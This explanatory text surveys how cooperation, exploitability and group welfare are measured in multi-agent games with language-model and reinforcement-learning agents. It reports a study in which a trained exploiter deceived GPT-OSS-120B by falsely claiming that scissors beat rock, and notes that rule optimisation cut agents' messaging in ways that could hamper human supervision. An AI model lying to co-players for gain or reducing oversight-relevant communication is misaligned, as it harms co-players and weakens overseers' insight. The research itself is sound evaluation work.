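The researchers trained three kinds of agent from the same small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B. They rewarded greedy agents for their own points and cooperators for the pair's total. They trained reciprocal agents with Advantage Alignment, which favours helping the other agent when recent rounds have gone well and hurting it when they have gone badly. The table shows average points per round.

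| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two reciprocal agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal agent and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal agent and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent that meets a cooperator gets 50.6 points, only 0.7 more than two cooperators get from each other. The cooperator loses 32.4 points, almost two-thirds of its payoff, yet an exploitability score based on the exploiter's gain would be close to zero. The gain is small because a cooperator already gives up the coins whenever the other agent values them more, so the greedy agent adds only coins worth 1 point each. Even an exploiter that got every coin in every round would average 55 points.

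A greedy agent gets 30.0 against a reciprocal agent, less than the 41.6 each agent gets when two reciprocal agents play together. But the reciprocal agent also drops to 26.2 against the greedy one, because cooperation breaks down. Its policy discourages exploitation but does not protect it from a co-player that is greedy anyway.

Piche and colleagues then trained exploiters against frozen opponents. One opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 17 times as many parameters as the exploiter. After roughly 50 training steps, the exploiter began to pull ahead, and the gap kept widening. One of its tactics, when it held scissors against rock, was to falsely claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The researchers saw the same pattern in a single training run against GPT-5 nano. They had set both opponents to low reasoning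 effort, so the results don't show how they would do at higher effort.

When the frozen opponent was a reciprocal agent, the new exploiter learned to cooperate. The attack failed, but Piche and colleagues say this is evidence of robustness only against the opponents they tried, not a worst-case guarantee. Two of the eight training runs meant to produce reciprocal agents produced greedy ones. A greedy agent is hard to exploit for the same reason as always-defect, so a tester should check how well the agents do in self-play before counting their resistance as a success.

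### Welfare Diplomacy: high welfare and high exploitability

Welfare Diplomacy, a 2023 board game variant by Mukobi and colleagues, was an early test of language models that reported both welfare and exploitability. Seven players compete for territory that contains supply centres. At the end of each game year, each player earns points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. Disarming therefore raises a player's score but leaves its territory open to attack. The games lasted ten game years, and players could send one another private messages.

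To measure welfare, the researchers had each model play all seven roles and computed the Nash product of the payoffs. GPT-4 scored highest. Claude 2.0 also did better than random play, but many of the other agents did not. The successful groups did well mainly by disarming together.

Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one or two of the seven players with exploiters. An exploiter behaved like the GPT-4 agent until the other players were down to ten units between them or three years had passed. It then switched to a policy that other researchers had trained to win the original, warlike version of Diplomacy. It returned to peaceful play when an exploiter had captured more than ten supply centres or two years remained, so that it could disarm and collect points. The team had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well, and relying on that test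 alone would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

Their measure of exploitability by a coalition of k players is

E(π, 𝒞ᵏ) = max over C in 𝒞ᵏ of [ min over i in C of ( uᵢ(π for the others, exploiters in C) − uᵢ(π) ) ]

Here π is the set of policies under test, 𝒞ᵏ is a chosen list of coalitions with k members, and uᵢ is player i's expected payoff. Each coalition's figure is the smallest gain that any of its members gets from exploiting, and the score is the highest of these figures. The score is positive only if every member of at least one listed coalition gains.

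A single exploiter could profit at the other agents' expense, even in groups with high welfare. High welfare in self-play had depended on no agent exploiting the others. The agents kept disarming while a neighbour was clearly attacking, failed to organise a joint defence, and still believed that exploiters had peaceful motives long after the attacks had begun.

The score was lower with two exploiters than with one, although together they conquered more of the map. They had to share what they took, and the formula counts only the smaller of their two gains. For example, if a single exploiter gains 6 points and two exploiters gain 5 and 2, the score falls from 6 to 2 even though the total gain rises from 6 to 7. The formula is meant to show whether a coalition has a reason to form. Measuring how much the victims lose requires a separate figure.

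The estimates are rough because each set of exploiters played only one game. The models tested were also from 2023, so the result is stronger evidence that the two measures can diverge than it is of how current models play.

### One victim or the whole group

In a two-player game, a hostile agent has only one possible victim. In a larger group, it can take from one co-player without affecting the rest, or ruin the whole group without gaining anything. Both can happen in the fishery. Suppose one agent in run A changes its behaviour while the others keep taking 10 tons a month as long as there are fish.

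| What the agent does | Change in its own catch (tons) | Change in the others' total catch (tons) | The lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks one co-player into giving up its 10 tons every month and takes them itself | +120 | −120 | Lasts |
| Takes 10 tons a month, then 60 in month 12 | +50 | 0 | Collapses in month 12 |
| Takes 60 tons in month 1 | −60 | −440 | Collapses in month 1 |

The agent that empties the lake in month 1 does the most damage, but it ends up with 60 tons instead of 120. A measure based on best responses would exclude it because no agent that planned ahead would act this way, though a careless agent might. The agent that waits until month 12 gains 50 tons without harming its co-players. The first agent harms one co-player badly, while the total catch and the survival time stay the same.

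The greedy newcomer in GovSim did damage beyond lowering equality. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on how to share the resource, then added a fifth agent told to maximise its own profit without concern for the others. The researchers again did 15 runs.

| Measure | Usual group of five | With a greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Survival time (months) | 9.3 | 6.6 |
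| Average payoff | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Efficiency | 55.0% | 31.3% |
| Equality score | 94.4% | 71.7% |
| Over-usage | 10.8% | 15.7% |

Every measure got worse, and the average payoff nearly halved. The drop in survival rate is the weakest evidence, because 5 of 15 runs survived instead of 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These figures cover the whole group and don't separate the newcomer's payoff from the other agents', so they show that the newcomer destabilised the group but not whether it gained from doing so. The newcomer was also following a prompt and had not been trained to exploit others. In one run it harvested a large amount in its first month, then cut back after the other agents talked to it. A skilled exploiter might have left the resource alone until shortly before the end.

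### Exploiting others

Exploitability measures how much others can gain from an agent. It can't be inferred from how much the agent takes from others, or vice versa. A player that chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors cannot be exploited and exploits nobody. Always-defect cannot be exploited either, but it takes everything it can from a cooperator. The exploiter that beat KataGo was easy for amateurs to beat. The reciprocal agents in Trust-and-Split held up fairly well against greedy agents, yet they got 44.9 points against cooperators, who got 37.1.

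*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measures the tendency to exploit. In each scenario, a language model sees what every agent has publicly promised to do, for example that three others will each catch 5 fish, and then chooses its own action. The model counts as lying if it breaks its own promise. Because some games offer more chances to profit from a broken promise than others, the paper lists every possible combination of promises, identifies those that offer such a chance, and calculates how often models take it. Otherwise, a model could look trustworthy just because the game gave it no reason to lie.

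Only one model acts in each scenario, so the test has no opponent that could exploit the model. A model could keep every promise and still be as easy to exploit as the agents in Welfare Diplomacy. A low exploitability score also doesn't show that an agent can be trusted around weaker co-players. To test that, a tester has to measure the co-players' payoffs, for instance by checking whether background agents do worse when the agent joins them.

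### The trade-off between cooperation and robustness

In a prisoner's dilemma where the players make no mistakes, tit-for-tat earns as much as always-cooperate in self-play and loses little to an exploiter. It therefore seems to be both cooperative and safe.

Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by accident in round 1. The other copies the defection in round 2, the first copies it back in round 3, and so on. Each player gets 15 points over ten rounds instead of 20. A more forgiving policy defects only after two defections in a row. If both players use it, the accident does no lasting harm, and their total is 39 points instead of 30. However, an exploiter can defect every other round, and in both of the last two, without being punished. It gains 6 points and the victim loses 12, whereas against tit-for-tat it can gain only 1 and the victim loses 2.

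How forgiving an agent should be depends on how often honest co-players make mistakes and how often it will meet an exploiter. An agent that works with others from the same company may reasonably forgive more than one that trades with strangers. A tester can run the same policy in self-play with occasional errors and against a trained exploiter, and report the results separately.

Retaliation is also harder to target in a large group. In a two-player game, a retaliatory defection hurts only its target. In the fishery, agents that punish an overfisher by catching more themselves also take fish from everyone who held back. And if the overfisher takes 60 tons in month 1, the fishery collapses before anyone can respond. Groups can do better with penalties that fall on one agent, such as the fines in Hughes and colleagues' games or the expulsion votes in Rehm's fishery, but a hostile agent can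 exploit these penalties by using them against a co-player that has done nothing wrong.

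## Combining measures that disagree

A group can improve on one measure because it is getting worse on another. This happened in a simulated orchard where Perolat and colleagues scored agents on efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

### More apples, less peace

Twelve agents pick apples in games of 1,000 steps. Apples grow back faster near other apples. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if more than four apples lie within two squares, a 1% chance if there are one or two, and no chance if there are none. A patch the agents strip bare therefore stays bare until the next game.

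The agents can also knock one another out of play with their beams, and peace is the average number of agents in play:

P = (n × T − total steps that agents spend out of play) ÷ T

With 12 agents and 1,000 steps, P is 12 if nobody hits anyone. A hundred hits, at 25 steps each, would remove 2,500 of the 12,000 agent-steps, so P would be 9.5. Missed shots and threats that keep other agents away don't lower the score.

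Training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity. For about the first 900 games, apples stayed plentiful. The agents found that tagging one another with the beam brought no benefit and stopped doing it, so peace rose. They then overpicked the apples and stripped the trees. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start, when they moved at random.

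The recovery began after about 1,500 games. When apples are scarce, an agent can gain by tagging a rival, which removes it before it can take the next apple. The agents learned this, and later learned to tag when apples were plentiful too. With fewer agents picking apples, efficiency and sustainability both recovered, sustainability to slightly above its starting level, while peace fell. A control experiment with the tagging beam disabled supports the link between tagging and the recovery, because sustainability ended up considerably lower and the agents often ran out of apples before the game was over.

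The agents still fought more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent earned more with a tagging policy than without one, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It drove the others out of a small territory, harvested sustainably inside it, and collected more apples than they did. The other eleven depleted the rest of the map. Restraint benefited the tagger because no other agent could take the apples it left to regrow.

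This kind of ownership reduced equality. Perolat and colleagues gave all the agents beams again and compared maps with and without walls. Inequality was greater on maps where each walled region had a single entrance, which one agent could guard, than on maps where regions had several entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region grew apples faster than the rest, the others never caught up.

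In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) found a milder conflict between measures. They trained programs to control four valves on a shared water supply and compared several learning algorithms. When all four controllers showed restraint, an algorithm called NeurComm had a higher total reward and better sustainability than the other two algorithms that let controllers exchange messages, but divided the rewards less evenly.

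### Weighted sums and products

The usual way to settle such conflicts is to combine the measures into one number. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, do this for six language-model agents that gather materials for two building projects:

stability = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict, or 0 if that is negative

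Productivity is the share of projects completed, survival is the share of agents alive at the end, and conflict is the number of aggressive actions, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The agents follow a written list of rules, and a search program rewrites the rules to raise the score.

| Rules the agents follow | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage opponents and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
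| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Rules found by the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

A stability score of 0.556 is close to the maximum, though it looks mediocre. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so at most two of the six can survive all 40 turns. The highest possible score is therefore 0.5 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.6.

The weights also imply trade-offs that a reader might reject. Constant conflict lowers the score by 0.2, as much as losing 40 percentage points of productivity. If the agents in the last row had fought all the time but kept the same productivity and survival, they would have scored 0.356, still well above the peaceful group in the second row. Under the simulation's rules, the society fails if both survivors belong to the same team, but the formula leaves this out, so such a group could still score 0.6.

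The weighted GovSim score in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* divides each of the five metrics by its maximum and reverses over-usage, so that higher is always better. Survival time, survival rate and low over-usage are each weighted 2/8, and catch and equality 1/8 each. The table applies these weights to the six fishery runs. It measures the catch against 600 tons and over-usage against equal shares. Each run is a separate test, so its survival rate is either 1 or 0.

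| Run | Survival time | Survival rate | Low over-usage | Catch | Equality | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steady restraint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B: scramble in month 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
| C: one agent takes everything | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| D: restraint, then a final grab | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| E: no fishing until month 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.88 |
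| F: too cautious | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.95 |

Run E scores higher than run C, although run E's agents caught only a sixth as much and left the lake empty. Run D also ends with an empty lake but comes second. Three of the five metrics concern sustainability, and a group that lasts twelve months gets half of the total score from survival time and survival rate alone. Weighting the metrics equally would reduce the problem but not remove it, because sustainability would still make up three-fifths of the score.

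Other scores multiply the measures together. The AI Economist, a simulation that Salesforce researchers built to design tax policies, multiplies equality by productivity, much like inequality-adjusted welfare. In the fishery, multiplying efficiency by equality gives run A a score of 1, run F 0.6 and run C 0.2.

The tester can multiply the two measures even if they have different units. Recording every catch in kilograms would multiply all the scores by 1,000 and leave their order unchanged. But the exponents in a product still act as weights. Plain multiplication gives each factor an exponent of 1, so an 11% rise in one makes up for a 10% fall in the other. If the tester raised equality to the power 0.3, run C would score 0.62 and rank above run F.

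### How weights reverse a ranking

Runs C and F are useful for testing weights because each is better on one measure.

| Run | Efficiency | Survival | Equality | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| F | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Run C scores 0.4 higher than run F on efficiency and 0.8 lower on equality, so it comes first whenever efficiency has more than twice the weight of equality. The weight on survival doesn't affect the ranking, because the lake lasts in both runs.

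Changing a measure's scale can also reverse the order. With weights of 0.55 for efficiency, 0.2 for survival and 0.25 for equality, run C beats run F by 0.80 to 0.78. Suppose the tester switches to Wei and colleagues' version of the equality score, which runs from 0 to 1 for any group size. Run C's equality falls from 0.2 to 0 and its total to 0.75, so run F wins. The weights are the same, but a unit of equality now stands for a smaller difference between payoffs. Publishing the weights is therefore not enough without also publishing how each measure was scaled.

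### One score or several

A company choosing between two models, or a regulator deciding whether to approve one, has to trade the measures off against one another, with or without a formula. A formula makes the trade-off explicit and lets everyone check whether the same formula was applied to every model. It also makes developers easier to hold to account, because with eight separate measures a developer can nearly always find one on which its new model improved. An automated search needs a single number as well. The program that Kumar and colleagues used, for example, had to select which sets of rules to keep.

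The main objection is that a single number hides value judgements. Following earlier work in welfare economics, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that any specific formula for social welfare depends on such judgements. They say their weights put productivity first, but somebody who cares most about avoiding conflict could not work out their own ranking from the stability scores alone. The objection is much weaker when researchers also publish the components, as Kumar and colleagues did, because readers can then apply their own weights.

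Gaming is harder to deal with. Anyone who optimises a combined score will look for the easiest way to raise it. On the weighted GovSim score, a group that never fishes gets 0.75 for sustainability before catch or equality is counted. Optimisation can also change things the score doesn't measure. Under the rules that the search found, communication fell to 0.9% of the agents' actions, compared with 62.2% under the helpful, harmless and honest rules. Communicating less helped productivity in this simulation, but if people had to supervise the agents by reading their messages, the loss could be serious, and the stability score would not reflect it.

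Separate scores don't prevent gaming, since a developer can optimise whichever measure gets the most attention. They also involve value judgements. GovSim reports three measures of sustainability and one of equality, so a reader who counts how many measures each model scores best on gives sustainability three times the weight of equality.

It is better to publish the separate scores and, where a decision requires a single number, to fix the weights before the test. The tester can then report how far the weights could change without changing the ranking. For example, run F is better than run C unless efficiency matters more than twice as much as equality, which the principals can decide for themselves. No choice of weights can make up for a missing measure. In run D the lake is dead, but the run scores 1 on efficiency, survival and equality, so its combined score is perfect whatever the weights.

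### Comparisons that need no weights

One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Economists usually apply the idea to people, calling a change a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. Applied to measures, it identifies the rankings that hold whatever positive weights the measures are given.

The six fishery runs form 15 pairs, and Pareto comparison on efficiency, survival time and equality ranks one run above the other in 11 of them. Runs A and D each dominate B, C, E and F. Run F dominates B and E, and E dominates B. Runs A and D tie. Run C can't be ranked against B, E or F because it is more efficient than all three but less equal.

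If the tester adds the number of fish left in the lake as a fourth measure, run A dominates run D, which breaks their tie. But D no longer dominates C or F, because their lakes are full and D's is empty. Adding a measure can break a tie or remove dominance, but it can never make one run dominate another when the existing measures disagree about them. Pareto comparison can therefore rank few pairs when the list of measures is long.

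In the orchard, the mature agents had slightly higher efficiency and sustainability than the untrained ones but less peace, so neither group dominates the other. The untrained agents may not even dominate the ones that stripped the trees bare, because those agents had largely stopped tagging by then.

Pareto comparison also ignores the size of differences. If one group leads by 0.001 on a single measure, neither group ranks higher, even if the other is far ahead on everything else. With only a few runs per model, a difference that small is likely to be noise, so the tester should decide in advance how large a difference must be to count.

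### Ranking models across many scenarios

A similar problem arises when a test includes many scenarios that rank the models differently. Payoffs from a price negotiation and a labour strike have no common unit, so averaging them again requires weights. Many testers use only the models' finishing order in each scenario. They can then treat each scenario as a voter that ranks the models, and use methods from chess and elections.

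Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, compete in nine scenarios. Four scenarios rank them X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and three rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y 7 to 2, Y beats Z 6 to 3, and Z beats X 5 to 4, so the majorities form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Four common methods for combining these rankings give four different results.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Gives each agent a rating that best predicts its wins and losses | X first, Y and Z tied |
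| Copeland | Counts how many other agents each agent beats by a majority | All three tied |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | X, Y, Z |
| Maximal lotteries | Finds a random choice of agent that no other choice would beat on average | Z 56%, X 33%, Y 11% |

Elo comes from chess. It assumes that each agent has a single strength and that the difference between two ratings determines the chance of winning:

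chance that a beats b = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of b − rating of a) ÷ 400))

Ratings work badly when three agents beat one another in a cycle, because no set of ratings can predict all three results. Copeland's method makes no assumption about strength, but it counts a 5–4 majority the same as a 9–0 one. Ranked pairs uses the size of each majority to decide which result in a cycle to ignore. Maximal lotteries keeps all the results and divides the probability among the agents in the cycle. For example, if Z beats X, Y beats Z, and X beats Y by the largest margin of the three, Z gets the largest share because it is the only agent that beats X, and Y loses heavily to X.

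The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can avoid such problems altogether. With three or more options, no rule for merging rankings can always follow unanimous preferences, order each pair using only the voters' views on that pair, and avoid giving one voter complete control. All four methods also depend on the choice of scenarios, so if a tester adds five more versions of the same negotiation, negotiation gets five more votes.

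Elo also depends on which agents take part. Adding an exact copy of Y gives X another opponent it usually beats and Z another opponent it usually loses to. Y and Z had equal ratings before, but now Y ranks above Z, although neither has changed. This matters for language models because developers often release several similar versions.

#### What changed in the Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues applied all four methods to the 26 entries in their contest, where language-model agents met unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar scenarios. The top five by Elo and a baseline agent then played one another in a final. The table shows the ranks of six entries, with shortened names.

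| Entry | Elo | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Maximal lotteries | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 1 | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 2 | 4 |
| Cgcal | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Loss Aversion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| V2V | 7 | 2 (tied) | 6 (tied) | 3 | did not play |

Megamind came first or joint first under every method in the main round. The order below it depended on the method, partly because the entries were so close. By the standard Elo formula, the leader would win only about 54% of its matches against the fifth-placed entry. Smith and colleagues also tried an experimental method that treats each run as a separate vote instead of averaging runs first. It put Fluffyagent first and Cgcal thirteenth.

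Changing the opponents affected the rankings more than changing the scoring method did. In the final, all four methods put Cgcal first, Fluffyagent second and Loss Aversion third. Megamind had ranked high in the main round, but that was a poor guide to how it would do against strong entries. In the final it came fourth by three of the methods and last by Elo, below the baseline agent.

The choice of method can also determine who reaches the final. If the organisers had selected the top five by ranked pairs, Cgcal would have missed the final it won. The ranked-pairs results need some caution, however, because Megamind's Copeland score means it beat all 25 other entries, so ranked pairs should have put it first on its own, not in a tie. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from how the researchers prepared the data.

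### Three rankings in CoopEval

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank models by payoffs instead of wins and report three rankings side by side. They tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The models played in every possible combination, each instructed to maximise its own points.

The simplest ranking uses a model's average payoff across all these combinations. This assumes that a model is equally likely to meet each of the six.

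A second ranking simulates selection. All six models start with equal shares of a population. Over 1,000 steps, models that earn more than average gain share and the others lose it, as if users were switching to whichever model earned the most. Each model's score is its payoff against the final population.

The third uses deviation ratings, which other researchers developed for games that are not zero-sum. The method models users' choices as a game in which each user picks a model. It considers stable patterns of choices, in which no user would gain by committing to a single model in advance. Among these, it selects one that makes the incentives to deviate as weak as possible. Models rank higher if users would lose less by switching to them. Adding copies of a model doesn't change the ranking, which avoids Elo's problem with near-identical versions.

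Tewolde and colleagues also changed the rules of the games to see what would make selfish agents cooperate:

- With repetition, the same agents play several rounds together.
- With reputation, agents change partners every round and see records of their new partners' past actions.
- With mediation, an agent can let a mediator choose for it, and everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance.
- With contracts, agents can agree on binding payments that depend on what each of them does.

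The table shows payoffs averaged over the models, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average payoff | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partners' records only | 0.32 | not computed |
| Reputation, with records of partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not computed |
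| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these changes can sustain full cooperation. The simpler form of reputation can do so in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and the others can do so in a more demanding kind. In practice, contracts worked far better than reputation, and giving agents more information about reputations made results slightly worse. Under the unchanged rules, selection nearly eliminated cooperation, as it had in the public goods game of Willis and colleagues. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection raised payoffs almost to the maximum. Whether competition between models harms the group therefore depends on the rules.

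The two Gemini 3 Flash versions did best overall, but the three rankings disagreed about other models. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average payoff of 0.56, compared with 0.78 for the much cheaper Qwen3-30B. After selection, Claude led 0.80 to 0.71, and its average deviation rank was also better, at 3.2 against 4.4. The error margins are nearly 0.3 for both average payoffs, so the reversal is only suggestive. Tewolde and colleagues plausibly suggest that Claude was sometimes too generous to models that occasionally defected, and that this reduced its payoff less as selection made those models rarer.

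Selection also removed gains that came from other models' losses. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Since full cooperation gives the highest total payoff in these games, the extra must have come from its co-players. After selection, it earned 1.00.

All three rankings measure how much a model earns for itself, which can differ sharply from what it does for the group. Under the unchanged rules, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and it came last in all three, so a user who followed any of them would have dropped it first. In the simulated population, models like GPT-4o died out and the average payoff fell by more than two-thirds.

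## Attribution by changing who is in the group

GPT-4o's results in CoopEval show that a model's own payoff is a poor guide to how it affects its group. Attribution means assigning shares of a group's outcome to individual agents or models.

The most direct way to find out how an agent affected a group's outcome is to keep the environment fixed, change which agents take part, and compare the outcomes. The log of a single run is not enough, because it records what each agent did but not how the run would have gone with another agent in its place.

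### Six ways to fill the seats

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so it has to test both cases. The first four designs in the table come from the paper's test suite, Melting Pot.

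| Design | Who takes part | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Only agents from the population under test | How well do these agents do among themselves? |
| Resident | A majority of tested agents and a few others | Does their cooperation survive a few strangers? |
| Visitor | A minority of tested agents among others | Can they fit into a group that has its own habits? |
| Universalization | Copies of one policy in every seat | What if everyone behaved like this agent? |
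| Replacement | The same group as before, except for one agent | What difference does this agent make to this group? |
| Mixture sweep | Every split between two kinds of agent | At what share does the outcome change? |

Self-play and universalization give the same result if all agents behave alike, but not if they specialise. In run C of the fishery, one agent catches all of the group's 600 tons. If all five agents copy the one that fishes, they empty the lake in the first month and catch 100 tons, and if they all copy an idle agent, they catch nothing. In a simulated chemistry game, Leibo and colleagues found that one set of agents did well in self-play but poorly under universalization. Some of the agents had learned policies that worked only if others played a different role.

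For the remaining designs, suppose that a tester has two models. Agents on the restrained model take 10 tons a month and agents on the greedy model take 15, for as long as there are fish. A mixture sweep gives these totals:

| Greedy agents out of five | Months the lake lasts | Group total (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 600 |
| 1 | 4 | 195 |
| 2 | 3 | 160 |
| 3 | 3 | 140 |
| 4 | 2 | 130 |
| 5 | 2 | 125 |

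Replacing one restrained agent with a greedy one lowers the group's total by 405 tons if the other four are restrained, but by only 5 tons if the other four are greedy. A replacement test therefore measures an agent's effect on one group, and the same agent can look disastrous in one group and harmless in another. The sweep shows the whole pattern, but the number of groups to test grows quickly. Ten models can fill five seats in 2,002 combinations, so a tester can usually try only some of them.

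### Focal and background agents

Melting Pot tests agents, called focal agents, alongside a background population they have never encountered in training. Each scenario combines one environment with one background population, and the first version of the suite had more than 80 scenarios in 21 environments. The researchers chose rewards that would train particular habits into the background agents. In Cleanup, for instance, some background agents clean the river only if others do.

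The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average payoff of the m focal agents:

F = (sum of Rᵢ over the focal agents) ÷ m

The researchers average F over many runs, drawing the agents for each run at random from the two populations. The table gives this average for the two fishery models. Some figures are approximate because GovSim allocates the last fish at random.

| Model under test | Design | Focal average (tons) | Background average (tons) |
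|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | Self-play | 120 | none present |
| Restrained | Resident: four, with one greedy agent | 36 | 51 |
| Restrained | Visitor: one, with four greedy agents | 20 | 28 |
| Greedy | Self-play | 25 | none present |
| Greedy | Resident: four, with one restrained agent | 28 | 20 |
| Greedy | Visitor: one, with four restrained agents | 51 | 36 |

Which model scores higher as a visitor depends on the group it joins, so a fair comparison puts both models in the same group. Among four restrained agents, a restrained visitor gets 120 tons and a greedy one gets 51. Among four greedy agents, a greedy visitor gets 25 tons and a restrained one gets 20. Comparing the greedy visitor's 51 tons with the restrained visitor's 20 is misleading because those visitors joined different groups.

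Leibo and colleagues found that self-play scores could be misleading in the same way. They trained some agents on their own rewards and others, called prosocial, on the group's average reward. In two coordination games, prosocial versions of two learning algorithms matched the ordinary versions in self-play but did little better than random agents in some test scenarios. Defectors could exploit the prosocial agents because they had met only cooperators in training. Prosocial agents also did worse on average across the suite, though in Cleanup only they did significantly better than random agents.

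The scores in those comparisons run from 0 for the worst agent tried in a scenario to 1 for the best. Extra agents trained directly on each scenario were meant to give a rough upper limit, but they were not always the best, and in Cleanup they failed because each pursued only its own reward. A score of 1 therefore does not prove that an agent did as well as possible.

### Effects on background agents

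Melting Pot's secondary measure is the background per-capita return, the same average taken over the background agents. It has to be compared with a baseline, and a natural one is the average those agents get when another agent of their kind replaces the visitor. In the fishery, a greedy visitor lowers the average of four restrained agents from 120 tons to 36, while a restrained visitor raises the average of four greedy agents from 25 tons to 28.

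Leibo and colleagues computed this measure for scenarios in which visitors did not outnumber background agents, leaving out zero-sum games. Background agents earned more on average with prosocial visitors than with selfish ones. The exceptions were mainly games that need close teamwork, where the prosocial agents had never learned to do their part.

A rise in the background return can also mean that the visitors are letting others exploit them. In a version of the game of chicken, prosocial visitors greatly raised the background agents' average payoff but made their payoffs slightly less equal. The researchers suggest this happened because only some background agents found a prosocial partner to exploit. The researchers set negative payoffs to zero before computing the equality score, which avoids the problems that losses cause in the formula but treats an agent that lost 50 points the same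 as one that gained nothing.

### The Concordia contest

In 2024, Smith and colleagues ran a contest that applied the resident and visitor designs to language-model agents. It drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so differences in score reflect the code around the model, such as the agent's memory and the steps it went through before acting. But the results describe only agents built on one small model, which at times failed to produce relevant output.

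The scenarios came from five settings: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and a reality show made up of small social dilemmas. Teams could practise on public versions, but the organisers scored the final agents on 14 new ones with unfamiliar co-players. The score was meant to be the share of agents that cooperated, but in practice a language model scored each agent on how the scenario turned out for it.

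The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score possible in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent, although 15 ranked above it by Elo rating. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to those scenarios.

### Ability profiles

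The average score of 0.426 doesn't show what the agents were bad at. Before the contest, the organisers tagged each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

The next step is to estimate these abilities for each agent. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, explain the method using an earlier contest based on Melting Pot, which had 23 teams and 51 new scenarios. Their model gives each entry a base chance ρ and seven abilities θ₁ to θ₇, all between 0 and 1:

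λⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario demands ability j, and ρ if it does not

expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

Suppose an entry has a base chance ρ of 0.95 and an ability θ of 0.6 for reciprocity, meaning returning favours and retaliating against harm. Its expected score is 0.95⁷ = 0.70 in a scenario with no demands and 0.6 × 0.95⁶ = 0.44 in one that demands only reciprocity. Raising the base chance to 0.98 increases these scores to 0.87 and 0.53, with no improvement in reciprocity. The Bayesian method starts with a broad range of possible values for ρ and each θ, then narrows the range to values that fit the entry's scores.

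The highest-scoring entries stood out for their base chance, while some lower-scoring entries had better estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions. The contest's organisers had also reported that the winner used hand-written rules for each environment. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading entries may have won by doing well where cooperation brought no advantage. An agent can therefore earn a high focal average through general competence, even in a contest meant to measure cooperation. In the Concordia contest, by contrast, the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion.

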